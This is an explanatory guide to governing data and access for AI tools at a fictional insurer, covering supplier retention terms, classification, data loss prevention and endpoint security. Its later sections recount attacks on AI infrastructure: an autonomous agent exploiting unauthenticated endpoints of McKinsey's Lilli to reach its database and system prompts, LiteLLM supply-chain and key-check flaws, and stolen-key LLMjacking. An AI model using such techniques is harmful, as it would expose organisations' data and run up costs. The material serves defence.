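OpenAI trains on conversations in the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT unless the user turns this off, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Even with training off, a thumbs-up on one reply can let OpenAI train on the whole conversation, as its *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for the files around a task. An employer that allows personal accounts "with training off" is therefore relying on every employee to set both controls correctly and avoid giving replies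 a thumbs-up. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit it from training models on business customers' content.

**Retention.** OpenAI erases a deleted chat within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same limit for consumers. If Anthropic's filters flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* applies the same period to businesses.

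The invented insurer requires approved systems to delete prompts after 30 days. Claude Enterprise can meet this rule because Anthropic lets customers choose any retention period of 30 days or more. ChatGPT Enterprise can't, because its shortest period is 90 days. For the chatbot, the problem is stored documents. OpenAI keeps endpoint logs for up to 30 days by default, but it keeps documents that a customer stores for retrieval until the customer deletes them, even under a zero-retention agreement.

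| Product | Trains on inputs? | How long the supplier keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| OpenAI: endpoint | Not by default | Logs up to 30 days; some features until the customer deletes the data |
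| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user allows it | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years, without names attached, if the user allows training |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | No | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit of 30 days or more |
| Anthropic: endpoint | No | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Google: Gemini, personal account | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
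| Google: Gemini in Workspace | Not without permission | In the office programs, 90 days or more; in the Gemini app, 3 to 36 months, or 72 hours with history off |

**Human review.** Google doesn't let people review Workspace customers' content without permission. OpenAI's staff and contractors may read chats on consumer accounts to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

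**Place of processing.** A supplier can store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ten places where eligible customers can choose to store data, including the UK, but only the US and Europe as choices for processing. A British company that picks the UK may therefore have its prompts processed abroad. For a few models, OpenAI also processes data in the United Arab Emirates. The regional service costs 10% more for models released since 5 March 2026.

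**Subcontractors and breaches.** OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives customers 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives them 15 and treats silence as consent, so someone at the customer has to read the notices. Anthropic promises to report a breach within 48 hours of learning of it, while OpenAI promises to do so "without undue delay" and sets no fixed deadline. European data protection law generally gives the customer another 72 hours to tell the regulator, so the regulator should hear of a breach at Anthropic within 120 hours of Anthropic discovering it.

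**Model changes.** Those addenda cover personal data, so a promise about model changes has to come from elsewhere in the contract. OpenAI sells some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so that developers can stay on one version. The fictional insurer should also ask how much notice it will get before the supplier retires that version, since it will need time to test the next one.

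### New models with new terms

Terms can also change when a customer moves to a newer model from the same supplier. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies from its strongest models for 30 days, wherever customers use them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Buying the model through a cloud company doesn't avoid the rule, because AWS blocks Claude Fable 5 until the customer agrees to share data with the model's provider.

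Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it would miss the pattern. Customers in regulated industries found the retention rule hard to accept. Anthropic is introducing an option in which customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, and automated systems check them and send any alerts to the customer's staff. Until that is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on some of the covered models for their internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, the latest two added on 9 November.

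OpenAI, by contrast, promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention and to look for patterns with automated checks that don't show its staff the content. However, it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice.

A developer at the fictional insurer could move the chatbot to a newer model by changing one line of code, and the supplier might then start keeping customer conversations that it used to discard. The insurer should require a new approval for each change of model, even when the supplier and the contract stay the same.

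## Classifying training and inference data

A supplier's terms settle what happens to data once a tool has them. The invented insurer still has to decide which data may go into which tool, and it can't leave 2,000 people to work that out prompt by prompt. A classification scheme makes the decision once for each kind of data. The insurer ranks its data in four levels by the harm that disclosure would do:

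- **Public:** material the insurer has published or would be happy to publish, such as policy wordings.
- **Internal:** material whose disclosure would be awkward but do little damage, such as staff notices and routine procedures.
- **Confidential:** material whose disclosure would harm a customer or the company, such as policy records and ordinary claim files.
- **Restricted:** material whose disclosure could do severe harm or break a specific law or contract, such as medical reports, bank details, fraud investigations and passwords.

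The University of California's *UC Protection Level Classification Guide* (2017) warns that classifying data too high adds cost and compliance work, while classifying it too low can lead to breaches.

### Integrity and availability

The insurer's policy wordings are public, but they still need protection because the chatbot uses them to answer customers. If someone changed one line so that burst pipes appeared to be excluded, the chatbot would turn away valid claims in the insurer's name. A scheme that considered only secrecy would leave the wordings unprotected. The University of California's *Classification of Information and IT Resources* covers both unauthorised changes and disclosure in its four protection levels. For public information, its lowest level, it names unauthorised modification as the main concern. It rates availability on a separate scale, from A1 to A4.

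US federal categorisation goes a step further and rates all three properties separately, which is how Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, describes the limits on its unclassified research. The invented insurer can do the same by keeping its four names for secrecy and adding a low, moderate or high rating for the other two:

| Data | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
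| Policy wordings in the chatbot's document store | Public | High | Moderate |
| Staff newsletter | Internal | Low | Low |
| Live policy records | Confidential | High | High |
| Past claims used for fine-tuning | Restricted | High | Low |

The past claims rate low on availability because the insurer needs them only when it retrains the model. The live policy records rate high because staff cannot answer customers or pay claims without them. A high rating for secrecy requires limits on who can read the data, a high rating for integrity requires limits on who can change them, and a high rating for availability requires backups and spare capacity.

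### What each system may receive

With the levels fixed, the insurer can write the table that staff and developers will actually use.

| Class | Office assistant | Customer chatbot | Claims model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes, from the approved store | Yes, from the approved store |
| Internal | Yes | No | Payment guidelines only |
| Confidential | Yes, if the user may open the file | The logged-in customer's own records only | Yes |
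| Restricted | No | Never retrieved, though customers may type their own details | Medical reports for the claim in hand only |

Public data do not need to be kept secret, and an employee reads whatever the office assistant drafts from them. But no employee checks the chatbot's replies, and a wrong repair price could skew hundreds of the claims model's suggestions before anyone noticed. The chatbot and the claims model should therefore take documents, even public ones, only from a store that a few named people can change.

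The office assistant can have internal data because its users are the staff the data are meant for, whereas the chatbot's users are outsiders. A note telling staff how to placate angry callers would do little damage if a customer saw it, but the chatbot doesn't need it. The claims model needs the payment guidelines but not the newsletter.

The insurer bought the office assistant to draft letters to customers, so the assistant needs access to confidential data. The permissions on each file determine which staff can access it. The chatbot must search using the customer number from the login, not one the customer types, or a customer could ask for someone else's claim. The claims model needs the claim file to value a claim, and it runs on the insurer's own machines, so no outside company receives the data.

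The rules in the restricted row are the most inconvenient. A handler would like the office assistant to summarise a 40-page medical report, but the summary would then spread through drafts, mail and shared folders. If the assistant simply refused, the handler could turn to a private phone, so the insurer should offer summaries inside the claims system. The claims model can use medical reports when someone is injured, but it has no use for bank details, and a fraud file would let an unproven suspicion affect the suggested payment. The chatbot should never retrieve restricted records, but no rule will stop customers from describing their injuries to it, so the insurer has to plan for restricted data arriving there.

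### Tables that institutions have published

Universities have published many such tables, and their differences are useful. Harvard Medical School's *Guidance and tools for secure, ethical use of AI at HMS* sets the highest data level each tool may receive, on a five-level scale. Automated meeting assistants are limited to Level 2 and licensed chat tools to Level 3. A few tools that staff must specially request may receive Level 4 data, but no AI tool may receive Level 5 data. Microsoft's Copilot is limited to Level 3 in ordinary use and Level 2 during meetings. This kind of scale is easy to remember, but it assumes that a tool fit for one level is fit for every level below it.

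That assumption fails when different laws protect data at the same level. The University of Arizona's *AI Tools & Data Use Guide* sets four data classes against seven tools. It allows a service called Soteria to receive health records but not student records, and the university's general AI service to receive student records but not health records, so neither tool ranks above the other. The invented insurer has the same problem in its restricted row, so the claims model's cell lists medical reports instead of a yes or no.

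Approval also depends on the contract behind a product. Southern Methodist University's (SMU) *Using AI Tools with University Data* limits Claude to public data, while NC State University's *Approved AI Solutions* lists the Team and Enterprise editions of Claude at "Red (Highly Sensitive)". The difference may be because SMU has no agreement for Claude, since its entry lacks the mark for products that require a university login. Copying another institution's table would therefore be a mistake. SMU also says that approving a platform doesn't approve its plug-ins and connectors, which may send data to other companies.

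Institutions differ most over free public tools. Arizona allows public data in them. Harvard Medical School bars them from its work, even for public data, because its agreements don't cover them. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff enter information marked OFFICIAL, its ordinary working level, subject to each agency's own rules. It forbids entering personal information or anything marked "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" or above. It also tells staff to assume that anything they enter could become public, which seems inconsistent with letting them enter unpublished material. Australia's Department of Finance has narrowed the permission to *non-sensitive* official information, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. The insurer's policy is closer to Harvard's, since it already forbids using personal accounts for work.

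### Ten practices for AI data

A class achieves nothing until somebody protects the data accordingly. The joint guidance that NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025 recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record where the data came from.
2. Check that nobody has altered the data in storage or in transit.
3. Sign each approved version digitally.
4. Process the data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive work.
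5. Classify the data and control access by class.
6. Encrypt the data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store the data on devices with certified encryption.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them.
10. Repeat the risk assessment as threats change.

Most of the practices on this list would also suit other systems, such as payroll. The first three matter more for AI because tampered training data produces a model that looks normal but behaves wrongly.

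The second practice relies on a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one digit in a claim produces a different code, so comparing codes reveals the change. However, an intruder who can edit both the file and the recorded code can hide the change. A *digital signature* prevents this because the signer creates it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The agencies advise using signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer.

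*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. The agencies want it in a signed ledger to which people can add entries but in which nobody can change old ones. For the past claims behind the invented insurer's model, the three practices might work together like this:

1. The claims data manager exports five years of closed claims, records the source and date, calculates the hash and signs it.
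2. An analyst removes duplicates. The result becomes version 2, with its own hash, a note of what changed and the analyst's signature. Version 1 stays as it was.
3. Before each training run, the training program checks the signature and the hash. If either check fails, the run stops and someone audits the data.
4. The record for each finished model includes the hash of the version that trained it.

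If the insurer learns a year later that version 2 contained planted records, it can use step 4 to identify which models to withdraw and step 2 to see whose change to examine first.

A signature proves who approved a version but doesn't verify its contents. If a repair firm had been submitting inflated invoices for years, the manager would sign them along with everything else. The agencies therefore also recommend checking for statistical anomalies before training. The insurer could check whether any firm's share of payments had jumped, but this might well miss a fraud that grew slowly.

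If the insurer retrains its model on handlers' corrections to suggested payments, those corrections are training data, and the agencies want them protected to the same standard. Otherwise, a handler colluding with a repair firm could use the "correct this" button to poison the model.

Data from the open web are harder to secure. Some large collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the content there, which the agencies call *split-view poisoning*. They estimate that controlling enough of a collection to poison it would cost about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for an image collection called COYO-700M. Anyone downloading the data can detect a later swap by checking it against a hash recorded when the list was made. The insurer doesn't scrape the web, but the open model it started from was probably trained on data like these. The agencies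 advise asking the maker to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A company giving away a model has little reason to certify this, so the insurer will often have to choose a reputable maker and test the model itself.

### The class of a model's output

Under the fifth practice, the agencies recommend generally giving an AI system's output the same class as its input, rather than creating separate guardrails for it. A model can repeat any part of its input, so nobody can know that a reply is harmless without reading it. When a prompt combines inputs of different classes, the rule most naturally means that the highest class applies to the whole reply.

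With retrieval, this rule can restrict a much larger share of replies than the share of files that are restricted. Suppose 2% of the insurer's files are restricted and an assistant retrieves ten for each request. If it picked them at random, about 18% of replies (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would draw on at least one restricted file and so count as restricted. Keeping restricted files out of the search avoids most of this problem.

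Suppose a manager asks for a two-line summary of a secret file on a fraud investigation and gets "The review should finish in May". The rule makes this seemingly harmless sentence restricted, which is justified because it would tell the customer concerned that she is under review if it reached her. Other summaries are harmless, such as a count of the open investigations across the whole country. The agencies' "in general" leaves room for exceptions, and the insurer should let the owner of the source file lower the class of a particular output and record why. Neither the model nor the person waiting for the summary should make that decision.

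The rule can also classify output too low. An employee might ask the office assistant to collect everything published about a claimant, including court records, a house listing, press photographs and a sports club's fixture list. Each item is public, so the rule makes the output public, even though the resulting dossier shows where she lives and when she is out. The University of California raises lower-risk items to its second-highest level when combining them increases the risk, and moves large sets of personal data to the top level when they contain comprehensive information about a person. The insurer can treat the input's class as a minimum and classify any profile of an identifiable person as at least confidential.

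The chatbot's replies often mix data from different classes. An answer about a burst pipe, for example, may combine public policy wording with the customer's confidential claim. The whole reply is then confidential, but the customer may still read it because the claim is hers. A management report with nine internal paragraphs and one restricted paragraph is harder to handle. Deleting the restricted paragraph isn't enough, because the model may have used the same source in the other nine. It is safer to regenerate the report from internal documents alone.

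Integrity follows the opposite rule, because a reply is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. If the claims model reads a signed price list and a stranger's invoice, its suggestion is only as trustworthy as the invoice.

Saving a reply can also change its legal status. Arizona tells staff that output about an identifiable student may become an education record, subject to retention and disclosure duties, once the university keeps it. It recommends removing personal details first and deleting the chat afterwards.

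### Data that policies forget

An AI system makes copies and by-products of its data, and many of them end up in places that no one thought to classify.

To search documents by meaning, retrieval software turns each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Embeddings look like gibberish, but they are not anonymous. An attacker who has them and the model that made them can often rebuild much of the wording, and the search index usually keeps the original text beside them. An embedding should therefore have the same classification and access list as its passage.

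A prompt log should have the same class as the most sensitive data users might type into the system. The insurer's chatbot log is therefore restricted, even though the chatbot never retrieves restricted records. Masking the log before storage could lower its class.

Test sets, the questions and correct answers used to check a model before release, take their secrecy rating from any real claims copied into them. They need protection even when they contain nothing personal, because a model that has trained on the answers will score well whether or not it is any good. The University of California gives exam questions and answers its second-highest level to protect academic integrity, and the same reasoning applies to test sets. The joint guidance also calls for training and evaluation data that don't overlap.

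Some applications save money by *caching* replies, or storing them to reuse when a similar question arrives. A cached reply to "What does my policy cover?" would leak the first customer's policy details if another customer received it. The insurer should share cached replies between customers only when every input was public, and tie every other cached reply to one customer's login.

The weights of the fine-tuned claims model belong in the restricted class because they may contain traces of the medical reports in past claims. Harvard Medical School applies its data levels to data that staff use to build or train a model, so a restricted dataset needs an approved place for training as well as for prompts. The class of the weights also affects who may query the model.

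### Masking and deletion

Masking replaces sensitive details with realistic substitutes that preserve the data's overall patterns. Before fine-tuning, the insurer could replace every name, address and policy number in the past claims with an invented one, and the model would still learn how damage relates to payment. For prompts, the application can send "Customer 17" to the supplier's model and restore the real name when the reply returns, so the supplier never receives the name.

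How far masking lowers the data's class depends on what information remains. The University of California puts patient records at its highest level and de-identified patient information at its second lowest, but only where the risk of re-identifying someone is negligible. Free text makes that condition hard to meet. A claim about "the village's only vet, who lost a leg in the flood" identifies him without naming him. *Differential privacy* gives a stronger guarantee by adding measured noise, which limits the effect of any one person's record on the result. The joint guidance warns that the noise can reduce accuracy and that privacy techniques can be expensive to run.

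When the insurer erases a claim, it must also find and delete any copies or by-products in the search index, the chat log, the cache, the test set, the training versions, the backups and the supplier's storage. It can't readily remove one claim from the model's weights and may have to retrain the model, so masking data before training saves work later.

For storage devices, the joint guidance recommends overwriting the data, using the drive's built-in block erase, or performing a *cryptographic erase*, which destroys the key to encrypted data. If the insurer encrypts each month's chat log with a separate key, it can make every copy of a month's log unreadable, including backups, by destroying that key.

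Secure deletion can conflict with the permanent ledger described above. The agencies accept that an organisation may need to delete old material. The insurer can reconcile the two by erasing a claims file but keeping its hash, date and signature. It should hash whole files, because someone could recover a single policy number from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matched.

### Labels and data loss prevention

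A *label* is a tag stored with a file or message that records its class so that software can act on it. *Data loss prevention* (DLP) software looks for sensitive content in transit and blocks, masks or reports it. Microsoft's products combine the two. One kind of rule keeps labelled files out of Copilot's answers. *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes another kind, which checks the prompt itself for patterns such as card numbers. Microsoft also lets customers stop Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains such a pattern.

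People can label the files they create by hand, but most company data are unlabelled documents, messages and recordings. In the NIST draft *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) tested commercial tools that label data automatically. They had four products each scan 25,884 files made from invented patient records. One product, set up to look for health information, marked 10,363 files "Health Information High". Another marked files containing health records "Health Info Low", because its levels depended on the number of matches in each document. The difference came from the rules people had written, which both products followed. The draft reports no error rates. It advises testing the rules on a small subset of the data first and keeping a record of each version.

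Labels can also pass from file to file. In the NIST tests, an attachment's label set the lowest class the sender could choose for the email. *Compliance Meets AI* (Jay_Cotton, 2025) reports that Microsoft's products pass labels on to content that Copilot generates. This applies the output rule without relying on people to remember it.

The coverage has had gaps that only appear in the release notes. Microsoft limited its block on labelled emails to those sent from 1 January 2025 onwards. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, the block on labelled files at first worked only for those in Microsoft's cloud storage and was later extended to files on a user's own computer. In a 2025 version of the documentation, Microsoft said that labelled items could still appear among a reply's citations, where a file name such as "Redundancies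 in the Leeds office" could itself disclose sensitive information.

### How many alarms are real

Pattern matching misses some restricted data and blocks some harmless data. Suppose the invented insurer's systems handle 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1% contain restricted data. If its DLP software detects 95% of the restricted prompts and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, it catches 950 restricted prompts, misses 50 and stops 1,980 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 2,930 alarms, or about 32%, are correct.

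In general, if *p* is the share of prompts that are restricted, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Setting | Caught | Missed | Wrongly stopped | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 990 | 10 | 1,980 | 33% |
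| False alarms fall to 0.5% | 950 | 50 | 495 | 66% |
| Only 0.1% of prompts are restricted | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 5% |
| A second check on every alarm | 931 | 69 | 198 | 82% |

Better detection barely increases the share of alarms that are real, because harmless prompts outnumber restricted ones by 99 to 1. The last row assumes a slower second check that confirms 98% of real alarms and dismisses 90% of false ones. This check spares staff 1,782 interruptions a day but lets another 19 restricted prompts through. The insurer might reject that tradeoff for medical reports going to an outside supplier, but would probably accept it for internal documents.

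The insurer can't have people review every alarm either, because 2,930 a day at two minutes each would take nearly 98 hours, or about 12 full-time staff. It could block outright only on reliable patterns, such as card numbers with a valid check digit. For weaker matches, it could show a warning and let the user confirm.

The detection rate is hard to measure because the software doesn't flag the prompts it misses. With 50 misses among 97,070 prompts that passed, a reviewer would have to read about 1,900 on average to find one. Planting invented restricted prompts is quicker. If the software catches 190 of 200 planted prompts, the true rate is probably between about 91% and 97%, or 30 to 90 misses a day.

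### When Copilot read labelled emails

A filter can also stop working without anyone changing its settings. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set DLP rules to prevent it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February and quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining systems.

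Microsoft told The Stack (*28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*) that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The user had written the emails involved. Ada Derana, citing the BBC, reported that the NHS in England, whose support site carried the notice, said no patient information had been exposed. The harm seems to have been small, but customers had set the rule to keep those emails away from the AI altogether, and it failed for about four weeks. The Stack also asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations. Microsoft's statement doesn't address this beyond its point about authorised access.

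The invented insurer's office assistant relies on the same kind of label to keep restricted files out, so it needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on labels. The simplest is to store medical reports and fraud files where the assistant's account has no access. The insurer should also test the labels regularly. Office 365 for IT Pros did this after the fix by sending a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot found the message but declined to reveal its contents. The insurer could plant a similar message in every mail folder and file store, and ask its assistant about each one every week and after every update.

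## Controlling who can call a model endpoint

Labels and filters protect the invented insurer's data only when requests go through its own applications. Someone who calls a model endpoint directly bypasses the chatbot's guardrails and search limits, and the insurer pays for every request. The endpoint therefore needs its own checks.

### The path of one request

When the customer with the burst pipe sends her question, it should go through five steps, some in the insurer's chatbot application and some at the supplier.

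1. Identity. The customer logs in, and the application then proves its own identity to the endpoint with a credential. The supplier never sees her login, so the application should keep a reference that ties each request to a customer.
2. Role. A rule decides whether this caller may do this. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a preprint from a company that sells such software, use rules with four parts: who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and in what circumstances. The chatbot application may send prompts to its own model in live service. It may not query the claims model or change either model's settings.
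3. Network path. The endpoint accepts calls only from the chatbot's servers. The claims model has no public address at all.
4. Quota. Software adds up the *tokens*, the word fragments in which suppliers measure and price text, and refuses requests above a limit for the customer or the application.
5. Record. The application notes the caller, the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the request went through.

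The network check can't replace the identity check, because an infected laptop in the insurer's office is on the right network. For this reason, NIST's zero trust guidance, as Raghav and colleagues summarise it, is not to trust any user or program based on its location alone.

The record of calls should also include refused requests. NIST points out in its overlay outline that even a command the system can't execute may draw a response that helps an attacker refine the next attempt. The record usually doesn't need the text of the conversation, and keeping that text in a separate, restricted log means fewer people need to open it. Full logs are valuable to attackers, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes open databases of AI interactions that included voice recordings.

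The policy should also specify what happens when a check fails. If the role check fails, the hypothetical insurer should refuse the request, since handlers can value claims by hand for an afternoon. If only the quota counter fails, the chatbot could keep running under a low fixed limit.

### Separating the right to query from other rights

Permission to ask a model questions shouldn't bring permission to change it. Whoever controls the settings can rewrite the system prompt or switch off a guardrail, and whoever can replace the model's files can substitute a different model. The insurer might divide the rights over its claims model like this:

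| Role | Query | Change settings | Read logs | Replace live model files | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Own claims, through the claims system | No | No | No | No |
| Application developer | Test copy, with invented claims | Proposes changes | Test logs only | No | No |
| Data scientist | Test copy | No | Test logs only | No | Yes, on signed data |
| Administrator | No | Applies changes that the model's owner has approved | Call records without text | Installs approved versions | No |
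| Security analyst | No | No | Yes, with a recorded reason | No | No |

Nobody in this table can both retrain the model and deploy the new version. A data scientist who wanted the model to favour one repair firm would have to get the retrained version past the owner and the administrator. The chatbot's supplier controls the model files and any retraining, so the insurer has only the first three rights to divide.

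A company with a single administrator can't split the work this finely, but it can give that person separate accounts for daily work and for changes, and have a second person approve anything that affects the live system. Roles also need regular review because, as NIST notes, the access that people and programs need changes over a system's life.

### Lilli and other open endpoints

Programs need the same separation, as a case at the consultancy McKinsey illustrates. On 28 February 2026 the security company CodeWall pointed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli, the assistant McKinsey built for its staff. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login.

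One of the 22 endpoints wrote users' searches to a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields into a database command, so the agent could put its own commands in a field name. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database, including 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall did not change them, but says an attacker could have done so with a single command and no change to the code. An endpoint that saves searches needs to write to one table. If its database account had allowed only that, the same flaw would have exposed little else.

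CodeWall sells security testing and did not publish its exact commands, so the public record doesn't independently confirm its account, as D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey says that it fixed the flaw within hours and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone unauthorised had accessed client data. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall mostly describes what an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey's denial covers only client data.

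No one had to trick the model, and a security director quoted in The Stack called the missing logins and the database flaw classic failures of application security. Rehme, Piontek and Marx then reviewed another large organisation's assistant and found the address of its internal service in code that the public web page sent to every visitor's browser. Keeping an address secret therefore offers little protection.

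The fictional insurer can guard against this by having its software reject every call without a login unless a developer has marked the endpoint as public and given a reason. Before each release, a test should call every endpoint without credentials and block the release if any endpoint not marked public accepts the call.

A company that runs models on its own machines with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, can expose them to the internet by changing one setting. By default, Ollama accepts calls only from the same machine. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama machines open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days. More than 48% advertised that their models could call tools, so a stranger might be able to use them to take actions as well as generate text.

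That total overstates how many were open at once. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the machines only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Many belonged to home users, not companies. Other counts vary with the method. Cisco Talos found 1,139 open Ollama servers in September 2025. When insecurestack ran the same search in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, it found more than 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the EU. Better indexing by the search engine probably explains part of the rise.

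Attackers constantly look for these servers. Decoy AI servers run by Pillar Security drew 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The insurer should scan its own public addresses from outside its network every week and treat any response from a model as an incident.

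### Ways of proving identity

A program can prove its identity with a secret key, which works like a password, or with an access token that soon expires. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens that measure text.) The two differ mainly in how much access a thief gains by stealing one.

| Method | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all applications | Almost nothing | One leak exposes every application; replacing the key interrupts them all; the record can't tell callers apart |
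| One key per application | Issuing, storing and replacing each key | A stolen key works until somebody notices and revokes it, often from any address |
| Short-lived access tokens tied to a workload | Setting up a token service; the endpoint must accept its tokens | Whoever takes over the workload can ask for new tokens; a loosely written rule admits the wrong program; the application stops if renewal fails |

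With the third method, the platform that runs the chatbot gives the chatbot program a signed statement of its identity. The program sends the statement to a token service, which checks the signature and looks up a rule such as "the live chatbot may query the chatbot's model". The service then returns an access token that lasts, for example, 15 minutes, and the program fetches another before it expires. The code therefore contains no long-lived secret that a developer could publish by accident.

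A token's short life matters because thieves use stolen keys quickly. GBHackers (2025) reports that when researchers at Entro Labs posted working Amazon cloud keys on public sites, strangers began trying them after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. Replacing keys every month is too slow to prevent this. A token that lasts 15 minutes would usually have expired before anyone tried it, and the fastest thief would have had six minutes to use it. But someone who has broken into the chatbot's server can use a token immediately.

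Staff shouldn't hold keys if they can log in through single sign-on, but attackers can steal login sessions too. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users, where visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token. The attackers could use the token to get in without a password or a second login step.

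Each credential a program uses should work for only one service. A family tyre shop in Brazil had a Google Maps key without this restriction, and the key also began to work for Google's Gemini models. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, the owner's family says this led to a bill of about $14,000.

### A gateway in front of every model

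A *gateway* is a program that sits between a company's applications and all the models they use. Applications prove their identity to the gateway, which holds the suppliers' keys and forwards the requests it allows. Developers never handle a supplier's key, all quotas and records are in one place, and cutting off an application takes one change. A gateway can also refuse any model that isn't on an approved list. This would stop the invented insurer's developer from editing one line to move the chatbot to a model with new retention terms.

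The drawback is that one program now holds every key. The open-source gateway LiteLLM had three serious security problems in 2026. In March, attackers published two malicious versions on the public site developers install it from. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that just installing the second one ran a program that stole credentials, though the site quarantined it within a few hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

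Dholakia and Jaffer report in *Security Update* that that version contained another flaw, which affected releases 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. The flaw was in the code that checks a caller's key, so an attacker who could reach the gateway could query its database without a key. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours after it appeared in GitHub's public database of security warnings. The attacker immediately targeted the three tables that held the applications' keys, the suppliers' keys and the gateway's settings. Clark saw no sign that anyone later used stolen keys.

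Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*, citing Google's research, reports that attackers also used a third LiteLLM flaw to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. At a company running an affected version, someone whose key only allowed them to query a model could therefore gain the access needed to manage it.

A gateway should therefore have no public address. Someone must be ready to install fixes within a day, and after any exposure the company should replace every key the gateway held, even without proof of theft. The gateway must also be the only route to the models, because if developers can open their own accounts with a supplier, the gateway's quotas and records cover only those who choose to use it.

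The invented insurer would gain little from a gateway yet. Its office assistant is a finished product that wouldn't use the gateway, so only one supplier's endpoint and one in-house model would. The supplier's own key settings can handle that. If the insurer had half a dozen applications and three suppliers, keeping keys and quotas consistent by hand would probably become a greater risk than running a gateway.

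### Stolen access and what it costs

Attackers steal model access to use it or sell it. Sysdig, a security company, named this *LLMjacking* in May 2024 and estimated a worst-case cost to the victim of $46,000 a day. Help Net Security, reporting on research by Google and its incident-response unit Mandiant, has since described real cases that cost more than $100,000 in one day and up to $1 million before the attackers lost access.

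Some groups break into companies and others resell the access. One reseller, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of top models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million, or almost $2 a call. Quotas should therefore limit tokens or spending, because a limit on the number of calls still allows very expensive ones.

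Small firms can lose even more in proportion. A three-person startup that normally spent about $180 a month with Google was billed $82,314 after about two days of misuse, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*.

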